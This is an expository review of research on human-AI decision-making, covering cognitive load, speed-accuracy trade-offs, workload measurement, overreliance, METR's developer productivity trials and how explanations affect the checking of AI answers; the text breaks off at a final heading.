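# Mental Effort, Speed and Decision Quality When People Work with AI

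## What is traded and how it is measured

Human-AI decision-making is the study of how people make choices with a computer's advice, such as a doctor reading a scan that software has already marked, a loan officer looking at a predicted risk of default, or a programmer deciding whether to accept a change that an AI agent proposes. The person usually makes the final decision. Designers can try to make people think more carefully by having them answer before seeing the advice, wait, read an explanation or approve each step. These measures take time and attention, and they do not always improve decisions.

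In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a swap. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and picked the one with the second most carbohydrate in the rest. One version of the screen showed the suggestion together with the meal (advice-first). In another, participants chose without help, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer (answer-first).

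Someone who has already settled on the potatoes when the AI suggests replacing the peas has a disagreement to sort out, while someone who sees the AI's suggestion first may never look hard at the potatoes. But answering first means doing the whole task before getting any help, for every meal, including the three in four where the AI was right. The extra time and mental effort are worthwhile only if they improve decision quality, meaning how often, or how nearly, the final decision is right, whoever contributed to it.

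### Mental effort and its limits

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands, relative to what a person can hold and process at once. It comes from cognitive load theory, which educational psychologists developed in the 1980s. The theory starts from working memory, the small store that holds information while a person works on it. George Miller estimated that it holds about seven items; Nelson Cowan later put the figure at about four chunks, a chunk being a meaningful group such as 911. The number also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives figures of around eight for digits, close to six for concrete words, and one or two for shaded cubes. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the limit, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*.

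The limit applies to new information. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, use the English word "characteristics" as an example. A fluent reader takes it in as one element, while someone learning to read has to process many interacting squiggles at once. The load from a screen full of evidence therefore depends on what the reader already knows. This matters when interpreting experiments on AI advice, because most of them recruit novices.

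The theory's classic division has three parts:

- **Intrinsic load** is the effort inherent in the task, given what the person already knows.
- **Extraneous load** comes from how someone has presented the task, such as having to hunt across two windows for facts that belong together.
- **Germane load** is the effort that goes into learning.

Sweller and his co-authors have since dropped germane load as a separate quantity. If germane load replaced extraneous load, better presentation would leave total load unchanged, but experiments showed that it fell. They now count only intrinsic and extraneous load as basic, and use "germane" for the working memory a person devotes to intrinsic load.

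The theory is about learning, so it applies to decisions only by analogy, but the analogy is useful. Making someone judge the meal first adds work on the problem itself, whereas making them click through three confirmation boxes adds extraneous load and probably nothing else. Sweller and colleagues also describe "transaction costs", the effort that people in a group spend on communicating and coordinating. In the experiments they review, groups learned more efficiently than individuals when the task was demanding, and less efficiently when it was easy, because coordinating then took more effort than it saved. For the same reason, reading an AI's advice on an easy question could plausibly take more effort than it saves.

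Psychologists often divide thinking into two modes. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that mostly work. System 2 is slow and analytical, and takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom use System 2 to assess each piece of AI advice, and instead act on a general impression of whether the AI is any good. Fast recognition of patterns learned from long experience is a large part of expertise, and experts' quick judgements are often good. But they are sometimes wrong, even when the stakes are high, so it is hard to know when to slow someone down.

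Need for Cognition is a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among participants in the meal experiment who had the AI's help, those in the lower half of the measure found the work harder than those in the upper half, rating its difficulty at 3.10 versus 2.62 on a five-point scale.

### Speed against accuracy

The speed-accuracy trade-off is the tendency for faster decisions to be less accurate. In 1911 the psychologist Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length, asked which was longer, and sorted the answers by how long each one took. Accuracy varied systematically with response time. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, credits this as the first demonstration of the trade-off for choices, and notes that later researchers also found it in ants, bumblebees and monkeys.

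In the leading explanation, a person samples noisy evidence, keeps a running estimate of the odds, and answers when the odds pass some threshold. Suppose a card player has to work out which of two decks they are drawing from, returning the card each time. One deck has two P cards for every Q card, and the other has two Qs for every P. Starting from even odds, every P doubles the odds on the first deck and every Q halves them. A player who stops at odds of 4 to 1 either way needs 3.6 draws on average and names the wrong deck 20% of the time. Waiting for 16 to 1 takes about 10.6 draws and lowers the error rate to 6%, and waiting for 64 to 1 takes about 17.4 draws and lowers it to 1.5%. The first seven extra draws therefore reduce errors by 14 percentage points, and the next seven by about four. Becker ran a similar experiment with lettered cards in 1958, and people's behaviour roughly fitted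 the theory.

The model assumes that more time brings more evidence. A 30-second delay before the AI's suggestion appears will do that only if the person spends it studying the meal, rather than looking at their phone. Heitz also warns that group averages mix up how hard a task is with how cautious people decided to be. If users of one interface are slower and more accurate than users of another, the interface may have helped them see more, or it may just have made them more careful. In the second case, telling them to take their time might have worked as well.

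### Measuring time and effort

*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), an experiment with augmented-reality displays, measured time from the start of each trial until the participant spoke their choice. This measure does not separate thinking from waiting or reading.

Effort has no natural unit, so most researchers ask people about it. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988 for use in aviation. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* draws on ratings of ten workload factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. The finished version has six scales, each running from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed the task felt), performance, effort and frustration. In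 the original procedure, the person also picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to their workload. The overall score is calculated by multiplying each rating by the number of times the person picked that scale, adding the six results and dividing by 15.

Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and take an unweighted average of the ratings, known as Raw TLX. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 29 studies that compared the two versions. Raw TLX was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and Hart concluded, "so it seems you can take your pick". But the choice can change the score a lot. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, got an average of 51.8 without weights and 65.3 with them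 from the same ratings. There is also no agreed "redline" above which workload counts as too high. NASA-TLX scores are useful for comparing two designs within one experiment, but not much use for comparing experiments.

Mental effort can also be measured by pupil size or by how well people keep up a second task, such as tapping a rhythm with one foot. However, the second task adds effort of its own, which can distort the measurement. Questionnaire results also depend on timing, as people report more effort in a single rating at the end than they do on average in ratings along the way.

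### Measuring decision quality

A single accuracy figure hides most of what a designer needs to know. Overreliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong; underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. To see either one, a researcher has to split the decisions by whether the AI was right. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, then

overall accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong).

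Two hypothetical designs illustrate why the split matters. Design B makes people think harder, so they catch more of the AI's errors but also reject some of its good advice.

| | Accuracy when AI is right | Accuracy when AI is wrong | Overall, AI right 75% of the time | Overall, AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 95% | 20% | 76.25% | 76.25% + 15 = 91.25% |
| Design B | 85% | 50% | 76.25% | 76.25% + 7 = 83.25% |

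With the weaker AI, the designs tie overall but fail on different cases. With the stronger AI, the same checking habits lower accuracy by eight points. The meal experiment produced a tie like the one with the weaker AI. Steps that made people think barely changed the overall share who found the right ingredient (57% against 56%), but raised it from 8% to 27% on meals where the AI was wrong.

People can also turn down bad advice and still choose wrongly. On those meals, about a quarter of the answers were neither the AI's suggestion nor the correct ingredient.

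Researchers measure overreliance in different ways. Buçinca and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI on questions where it was wrong. A stricter approach counts only cases where the person would have been correct without the AI. For people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) counts a missed error as overreliance and a needless correction or doubt as underreliance. None of these approaches measures trust, which is an attitude. People may rely on a system they distrust because they have little choice.

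Agreement alone does not show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. The simplest remedy is to record the person's own answer before showing the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used a sequential procedure, with the decision made in more than one step. But answering first is one of the steps whose effect designers want to know, so reliance rates from such experiments may not match those in ordinary software that shows the advice immediately.

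### When the measures disagree

Tasks that take longer often don't feel harder, and greater effort often doesn't make people more accurate. When Pahr and Di Bartolomeo had people rate the workload of filling in the NASA-TLX questionnaire itself, the full version took a median of 156 seconds and the short one 81, yet time pressure contributed little to the workload in either group. Frustration, however, was 70 with the full version and 40 with the short one. It is plausible that people mind tedium more than the time a task takes, but with seven people in one group and ten in the other, this study is very weak evidence for it.

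*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 134 industrial decision-makers used either a conventional dashboard or a chat interface built on a large language model. The chat interface lowered reported workload and sped up the less demanding tasks, though both advantages shrank as tasks became more complex. Neither interface made participants consistently more accurate. A company that measured only workload could therefore wrongly expect the chat interface to improve decisions.

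The reversal was sharper in the meal experiment, where people who worked without AI rated the task hardest, at 3.66 out of five against roughly 2.85 for those with help. On the meals the AI got wrong, they found the right ingredient 49% of the time, far more often than people who had seen its advice. But high effort does not guarantee quality. Hart points out that watching a display on which almost nothing happens can produce very high workload ratings because it is boring.

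### Autonomy and robustness

Autonomy is the person's control over the decision, including whether to see, use or overrule the AI's advice. One version of the meal screen showed the suggestion only if participants clicked a button, partly because unsolicited advice can provoke reactance, a resistance to being told what to do. An answer-first design, which makes people answer before they see the advice, leaves them the final choice but decides for them when to look, so it can feel like an imposition even though it protects their judgement.

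Robustness is the quality of decisions in cases where the AI is wrong, shown in the second column of figures in the table above. Autonomy does not guarantee robustness, because a person who has full power to overrule the AI but never does so will repeat all of its errors.

### Origins in automation and medicine

These worries are older than current AI. Automation researchers called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse", and they used "automation bias" for the habit of going along with the machine. They also described the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who only supervise lose track of the situation and cannot step in well when something fails. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) lists this problem among the current risks of working with AI. NASA-TLX spread through the same field. About a quarter of the 550 papers in Hart's survey dealt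 with systems such as automation and decision aids.

The remedy of adding a step to a decision came largely from medicine. Diagnostic errors often arise because a doctor who knows enough puts the information together badly or settles on an answer too soon. Medical schools can teach doctors about these biases in advance, and hospitals can add a step at the moment of decision, such as a checklist, a diagnostic time-out (a deliberate pause before committing to a diagnosis) or a request to rule out an alternative explicitly. A step like this, which makes people think before they accept an answer, is called a cognitive forcing function. Buçinca and colleagues tried such steps on AI advice because the clinical studies they cite found that these steps improved diagnostic accuracy more than teaching alone.

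## Where the time goes when people work with an AI

Getting help from an AI takes several steps even before a designer adds any more. The person writes a request, waits for the reply, then reads and checks it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, treat the time a task takes with AI as the sum of these parts:

time with AI = writing the request + waiting + reading and checking the reply

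AI saves time only when asking for an answer and checking it take less time than the person would need alone. Thinking of ten synonyms for "enjoy" can take a few minutes, while asking for them takes one line and checking them takes a glance. AI saves no time for someone who can already think of an Olympic medallist and needs to name one, because typing the name is faster than typing the question.

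The sum also assumes that the reply is usable. Suppose a share *q* of replies are not, and the person then has to start again from scratch. The average becomes

average time with AI = request + waiting + checking + *q* × (time alone)

Suppose a job takes 60 minutes to do alone, or 20 minutes to request from an AI, wait for and check. If the AI always succeeds, it saves 40 minutes. If it fails half the time, it saves an average of only 10, because the person spends the 20 minutes every time and then has to do the 60-minute job alone in half the cases. If it fails two times in three, it saves nothing. This assumes that the person spots every failure and learns nothing useful from it. The verification cost is the time and effort needed to find out whether the AI's answer is right. People can always work faster by not checking, but then any errors stay in the work.

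Waiting for the AI used to be the smallest part of the time spent. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Yu and colleagues used, took 2.89 seconds to reply on average. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in tests Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a much newer model, took more than four minutes to begin its output and averaged 45 minutes per benchmark task. Those tasks are far bigger than naming a medallist, so the figures are not directly comparable. Someone who does other work during a 45-minute wait also loses much less than 45 minutes.

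### The speedup illusion on simple tasks

Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether people can tell when AI will save them time. They wrote 24 short tasks, six in each of four groups: looking up information, processing it, explaining or following a procedure, and creating or editing text. Some were easy (name one Olympic medallist) and some harder (name ten).

The 1,237 participants were American adults. In the prediction group, 401 people read the tasks and estimated how long each would take them alone and with help. Some were asked about help from an AI, and others about help from another participant described as highly intelligent. The remaining 836 did the tasks, either alone or with a GPT-4o chat window on the page, while a hidden timer ran. After each task they answered five questions from the NASA-TLX. The researchers used separate groups because thinking about a task beforehand may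 make people faster at it, but a few participants ended up in both.

People expected the AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task, and the intelligent stranger to save them 17. Their predictions of how long they would take unaided were off by less than three seconds on average, partly because opposite errors cancelled out. They guessed about 29 seconds too low on processing information and 24 seconds too high on creating text. With AI, however, the work took 57.8 seconds longer than they had predicted, so the real saving was roughly ten seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

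The harder tasks were about 26 seconds faster with AI, but the easy ones were no faster. Only three individual tasks were significantly faster: finding ten other words for "enjoy", summarising a long article and editing a long text. All three involve reading or producing a lot of words, which a language model does in seconds.

GPT-4o replied so quickly that people spent nearly all of the assisted time writing requests and dealing with replies. Overall, the two took about equally long, but on the information-processing tasks, writing requests took 33 seconds longer. This split is approximate because writing time was measured up to the person's last request, so in longer conversations it included reading the earlier replies. However, more than 70% of conversations had only one request.

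Some participants did most of the work before the AI started. One found the article too long to paste, so they described it from memory and had the AI expand on the description. Others copied the instructions straight into the chat, and these copies made up 18.5% of all requests. Copying made the task feel slightly easier, by 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, but did not make it significantly quicker.

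The AI was least helpful on a logic problem. Participants read an argument: if it is raining and sunny, there is a rainbow; there is no rainbow; so either it is not raining or it is not sunny. They had to build a similar argument from three statements: there is water in the pot, the pot is on the stove, and the water gets heated. They only needed to swap in the new statements: if there is water in the pot and the pot is on the stove, the water gets heated; the water does not get heated; so either there is no water in the pot or the pot is not on the stove.

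GPT-4o tended to give long replies that were hard to follow. In one, it named the argument's form, modus tollens (if A implies B, and B is false, then A is false), and restated everything in terms of P, Q and R. The participant complained that it was "getting a bit abstruse" and asked for something simpler. On this problem, dealing with the reply took 114 seconds longer than writing the request. People with the AI took 111 seconds longer than people without it, although the prediction group had expected the AI to save 136 seconds. Their prediction was off by about four minutes on a task that should take less than five. A reply containing only the new argument would probably have avoided most of the extra time.

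Even so, the work felt easier with AI. Average effort fell by 0.61 points on the seven-point scale. The drop in effort was significant on 15 of the 24 tasks, compared with three for the drop in time. Time and effort were only weakly correlated (0.26).

The researchers left out wrong, careless and off-topic answers, which made up 6.3% of unaided answers and 4.0% of assisted ones. The experiment therefore compares the speed of acceptable answers and provides no evidence about decision quality. GPT-4o is also far behind current models. A better model might have handled the logic problem in two sentences, but it would not help much with questions that take as long to type as to answer.

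### METR's 2025 trial with experienced developers

Tasks of under five minutes don't leave AI much time to save. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with longer and more realistic tasks. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 programmers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Those models are long out of date, so the size of the result can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

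The developers listed 246 real jobs from their own projects, such as bugs to fix and features to add, averaging two hours each. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. For each job, the developer first forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI, though they never had to use it. They recorded their screens and reported how long each job took, including time spent on changes after another programmer reviewed the work. METR paid them $150 an hour.

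Developers' jobs took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. (The raw averages differed by 34%, but the 19% corrects for the jobs in the AI group happening to be slightly harder.) The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. On a job that takes two hours without AI, they would spend about two hours and 23 minutes but believe they had spent an hour and 36. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% cut on average and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

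Screen recordings show that when developers were allowed to use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share doing nothing visible on screen. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it, which together come to roughly 16 minutes of a two-hour job. They also spent time writing requests to the AI. One developer reported going on Twitter during the waits.

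Becker and colleagues looked into 20 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, mixed or no evidence for nine, and evidence against six. Most of the five fit the sum given earlier:

- **The developers knew their projects very well**, so they were quick without help. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best.
- **The AI was unreliable.** Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% said that they often had to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the result away.
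- **The projects were large and complicated**, and developers said that the AI did worse in such settings.
- **Much of what the developers knew was not written down**, such as which odd-looking line had to stay for the sake of older data. The AI had no access to that knowledge.
- **They were too optimistic about AI.** Because using it was optional, people who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped.

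Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of these explanations, since a trial with 16 people is too small to compare subgroups reliably. The evidence went against some more mundane explanations, such as unfamiliar editing software, cheating, or models that were already outdated at the time. The effect of practice is harder to judge, since more experience with Cursor made no clear difference over the first 50 hours, but the one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI.

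### Newer measurements

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together completed more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using agents, AI systems that can carry out a whole job with little supervision. METR (2026) published the results in February, and they looked quite different from the first trial's:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
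|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

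A trial can miss a large effect when developers hold back the tasks that AI would speed up most. Suppose a developer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer holds back the five that AI speeds up, the trial will measure no saving. A reanalysis of METR's data is consistent with this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off some of the people who most disliked working without AI.

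Agents also made it possible to count the same time twice. If a developer fixes one bug while an agent fixes another, both may be done in 40 minutes. But if the developer records 40 minutes for each, the trial's total is 80 minutes. Some developers told METR they found it hard to say how long such tasks had taken.

METR thinks that the true speedup was probably larger than the one it measured, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. That seems right, but the data are weak evidence for how much faster they were.

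METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids most of these problems. Every participant tried to speed up the same script for training an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, participants could not hold back tasks, and the study measured working time rather than elapsed time. But because the pilot compared one AI with another, it does not show how long the job would have taken without AI. It also used only one task, on which progress is unusually easy to check by timing the script.

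Newer tools don't always save time either. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), robotics developers at a company tried six tasks, each attempted by two people with an AI agent and two without. On the first day, developers using the agent finished 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit, compared with 9 of 12 for those without it, and they were not faster on any task. On one 30-minute task, the two people working alone finished in 14 and 26 minutes, while both people using the agent ran out of time. With so few people, this is little more than anecdotal evidence, but it is recent and comes from a real workplace.

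### Time that moves to other people, or to later

Timing one person on one task misses any work that AI passes on to someone else. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed records of 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 companies. They compared companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive, but the companies' output did not rise to match. When programmers used AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it is added to the codebase. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Some of the time that programmers saved writing code was therefore offset by the extra time their colleagues spent checking it.

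The drawbacks of working with an AI can also appear later, so timing only the first task can miss them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote code with or without an agent and then had to extend it. Those who used the agent were more accurate on the first task, but they understood their code less well and were no more accurate when extending it. Participants still preferred having the agent.

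### Why easier work can feel faster

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One reason for the gap is that AI changes which tasks people do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in a fraction of the usual time, but might not have made the chart at all without it.

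Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

Yu and colleagues think that people mistake saved effort for saved time. Four minutes spent struggling to write a paragraph feel longer than four minutes spent asking an AI for one and reading it over. They cite earlier research in which people's sense of time changed with how pleasant an experience was and how much thought it took. The mistake is also hard to notice in ordinary work. People rarely do the same job both with and without AI, so they usually have to imagine how long it would have taken without AI, and they can easily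 assume that the harder way would also have been slower.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the illusion. The people who made the predictions had not done the tasks with AI immediately beforehand, so any impression of ease must have come from earlier use. Yet those who used AI more often did not expect it to save more time. Participants who disliked thinking, as measured by two items on the Need for Cognition scale, did expect larger savings, but the result for each item was only just statistically significant.

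Yu and colleagues also suggest that people know their own pace from experience but lack that experience of how an AI works. That would explain why their guesses about AI were less accurate, but not why they were so optimistic. People don't know how a stranger works either, and they expected a quarter as much help from the stranger. AI's reputation for speed may account for some of the difference.

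The developers in METR's 2025 trial are a better test, because they had done the work and still thought AI had made them faster. One said that using AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor, which suggests they benefited from it, and less effort may well have been part of the benefit. A programmer might reasonably accept slower work if it takes less effort. But they should know they are making that trade, and these developers didn't, because they thought AI was also saving them time.

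AI does not reduce every kind of effort. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) gave programmers 25 minutes for a set of coding tasks and compared NASA-TLX workload ratings from 62 people who had AI with those from 14 who did not. The group without AI reported more time pressure, effort and frustration, but the group with AI rated the mental demand slightly higher. The comparison group was small, but if the pattern holds, AI may feel fast partly because people feel less rushed, even when they are thinking just as hard.

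In the 2025 trial, developers could tell which jobs suited AI better than others, but not how much time it would save them. The slowdown with AI shrank steadily as the saving they forecast grew, and jobs with a forecast saving of a third or more were no slower with AI. A team that wants to know how much time AI saves will have to time some jobs with it and some without, choosing at random which jobs use it.

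## Why people check the AI's answer or skip the check

Someone who gets an answer from an AI can accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. Accepting takes almost no effort, so it is tempting even for people who know the AI makes mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people pick whichever option seems to give the most benefit for the effort. If so, designers can reduce overreliance by making answers easier to check or right answers more rewarding.

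The idea comes from behavioural economics, where researchers assume that people weigh mental effort against what they expect to gain. People often do this without being aware of it, so a "choice" in this sense doesn't have to be deliberate.

### Comparing the three options

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the comparison in words, but a simple version needs only four symbols:

- *B* is the benefit of a right answer.
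- *p* is the probability that the AI is right.
- *T* is the effort of doing the task alone.
- *V* is the verification cost.

*B*, *T* and *V* have to be in the same units, such as points. Suppose that people who do the task themselves always get it right, that a wrong answer is worth nothing, and that a check always reveals an error, after which the person does the task alone. The three options are then worth:

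accepting = *pB*

doing the task alone = *B* − *T*

checking = *B* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*T*

The last term is included because a person who finds an error has already done the check and still has to do the task. Checking is better than accepting the answer when *V* is less than (1 − *p*)(*B* − *T*), and better than doing the task alone when *V* is less than *pT*.

Take a right answer worth 100 points and an AI that is right 80% of the time. These invented figures show the value of each option for an easy task and a hard one:

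| | Easy task (*T* = 5) | Hard task (*T* = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 80 | 80 |
| Do the task alone | 95 | 60 |
| Check, if *V* = 16 | 83 | 76 |
| Check, if *V* = 8 | 91 | 84 |

On the hard task, when a check deducts 16 points, the best choice is to accept the AI's answer without checking it. Halving the deduction to 8 points makes checking the best choice, and the person then catches the AI's errors. On the easy task, the smaller deduction changes nothing, because doing the task alone is best either way.

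A 16-point check isn't worthwhile, even though redoing the hard task takes 40 points. Checking is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents would lose more points than the check takes, and a better AI makes fewer errors. If the AI were right 95% of the time, accepting its answer on the hard task would be worth 95 points, while using the 8-point check would be worth only 90. People would then have good reason to stop checking, and the few remaining errors would get through.

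### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account on people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Participants had to work out which of a maze's four possible exits was the real one. The mazes were easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests.

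Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, or read it as a list of directions (such as "left, up, right, up"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

The five studies included 731 people in all, and some samples overlapped. The first study had 340 people and compared suggestions with and without a highlighted path. The second added 170 people who got written directions and compared them with the 170 from the first study who saw highlights. In the fourth, 114 people did hard mazes and earned one cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

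| Comparison | People | Difference in overreliance | 95% interval | Did the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium against easy mazes, no path shown | 85 | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 | Yes |
| No path against highlights, easy mazes | 170 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 | Yes (they predicted no difference) |
| No path against highlights, medium mazes | 170 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 | No |
| No path against highlights, hard mazes | 170 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 | Yes |
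| Written directions against highlights, medium mazes | 170 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 | Yes |
| Written directions against highlights, hard mazes | 170 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 | Yes |
| One-cent against 50-cent bonus, hard mazes | 114 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 | Yes |

A positive difference means more overreliance in the condition named first. The figures are estimates from a statistical model, not percentages. If they are differences in log-odds, as they appear to be, the 1.74 for hard mazes means the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high without the highlighted path. The bonus had a smaller effect, changing the odds by a factor of about 2.5, even though one payment was 50 times the other.

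The third study tried to make the AI's errors as obvious as possible. For 16 new participants, the highlighted path stopped at the wall, and for another 15, it turned blue after crossing the wall. Overreliance with the blue path was 0%. Those 15 people saw only three wrong answers each, so the true rate could be a few per cent, but the result suggests that people seldom go along with an AI when they can plainly see that it is wrong.

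The fifth study measured how much pay 76 people would give up for an explanation. They could do a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or get an explanation as well and earn fewer credits. The lower offer started at 50 credits and moved up or down after each choice. After five choices, the difference between that offer and 100 credits was taken as the value of the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for explanations that used highlights on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. Both differences were as predicted, but 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

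Nine of the eleven hypotheses held. One of the two that failed concerned personality, as the effect of the highlights on hard mazes did not depend on Need for Cognition. The other failure is harder for the account to explain. When people saw no path, they overrelied far more on medium mazes than on easy ones, which left plenty of room for highlights to reduce overreliance, but the highlights had no clear effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough.

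The researchers had needed a similar explanation for their first two experiments, which used questions about Wikipedia text. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five, with highlights marking the answer. The expected effect did not appear to be large, so they stopped early and switched to mazes. They now think five paragraphs were too easy to skim, which may well be right, since many participants reported skimming or searching. But if researchers judge how much effort a task takes only after seeing the result, they can make their account fit almost any result. A stricter test would measure how long each check takes before running the experiment, then predict which AI explanations will work.

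### When an explanation is worth reading

The written directions gave the same route as the highlights, but readers had to trace dozens of steps across the maze to use them. In an exploratory analysis, people who had the directions overrelied on the AI about as much as people who had no explanation, whatever the size of the maze. An explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking the answer less work than redoing the task, and otherwise it mainly gives people more to read.

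Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, apply the same reasoning to explanations in general. They point out that mazes resemble a well-known class of problems in computer science in which finding a solution is slow but confirming one is fast. Most explanations of AI advice, however, list the factors that influenced the AI most, such as a defendant's age or certain words in a film review. Such a list describes how the AI reached its answer, but the answer can still be wrong when the factors look sensible, or right when they look odd.

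The type of explanation matters less than what it lets the reader confirm. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighting a film reviewer's praise for the special effects doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Changing the question can also make a good explanation useless. A path to one exit shows that the exit can be reached, but not that it is the nearest. To confirm that, Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to every exit.

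Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from published studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with the AI's suggestion and confidence score and no explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, after the results had been published.

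Designers can also make checking easier without explaining anything. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, gave 17 programmers five AI-written suggestions for each of two tasks. Eight used an editor that continuously displayed the values each line of code produced, while the other nine had to run the code and print the values themselves. All six failures to judge the suggestions properly occurred in the second group. On one task, three people accepted code that broke ties in the wrong order, including one who believed a comment in the code that described its handling of ties as correct. On the other task, that same person and two others ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions worked. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant on either task, so the result is only suggestive, but it illustrates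 how a laborious check can cause both kinds of error, since people may skimp on it or never finish it.

Vasconcelos says in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to verify than doing the task itself, and that "maybe we need to build some".

### Strategic choice or rules of thumb?

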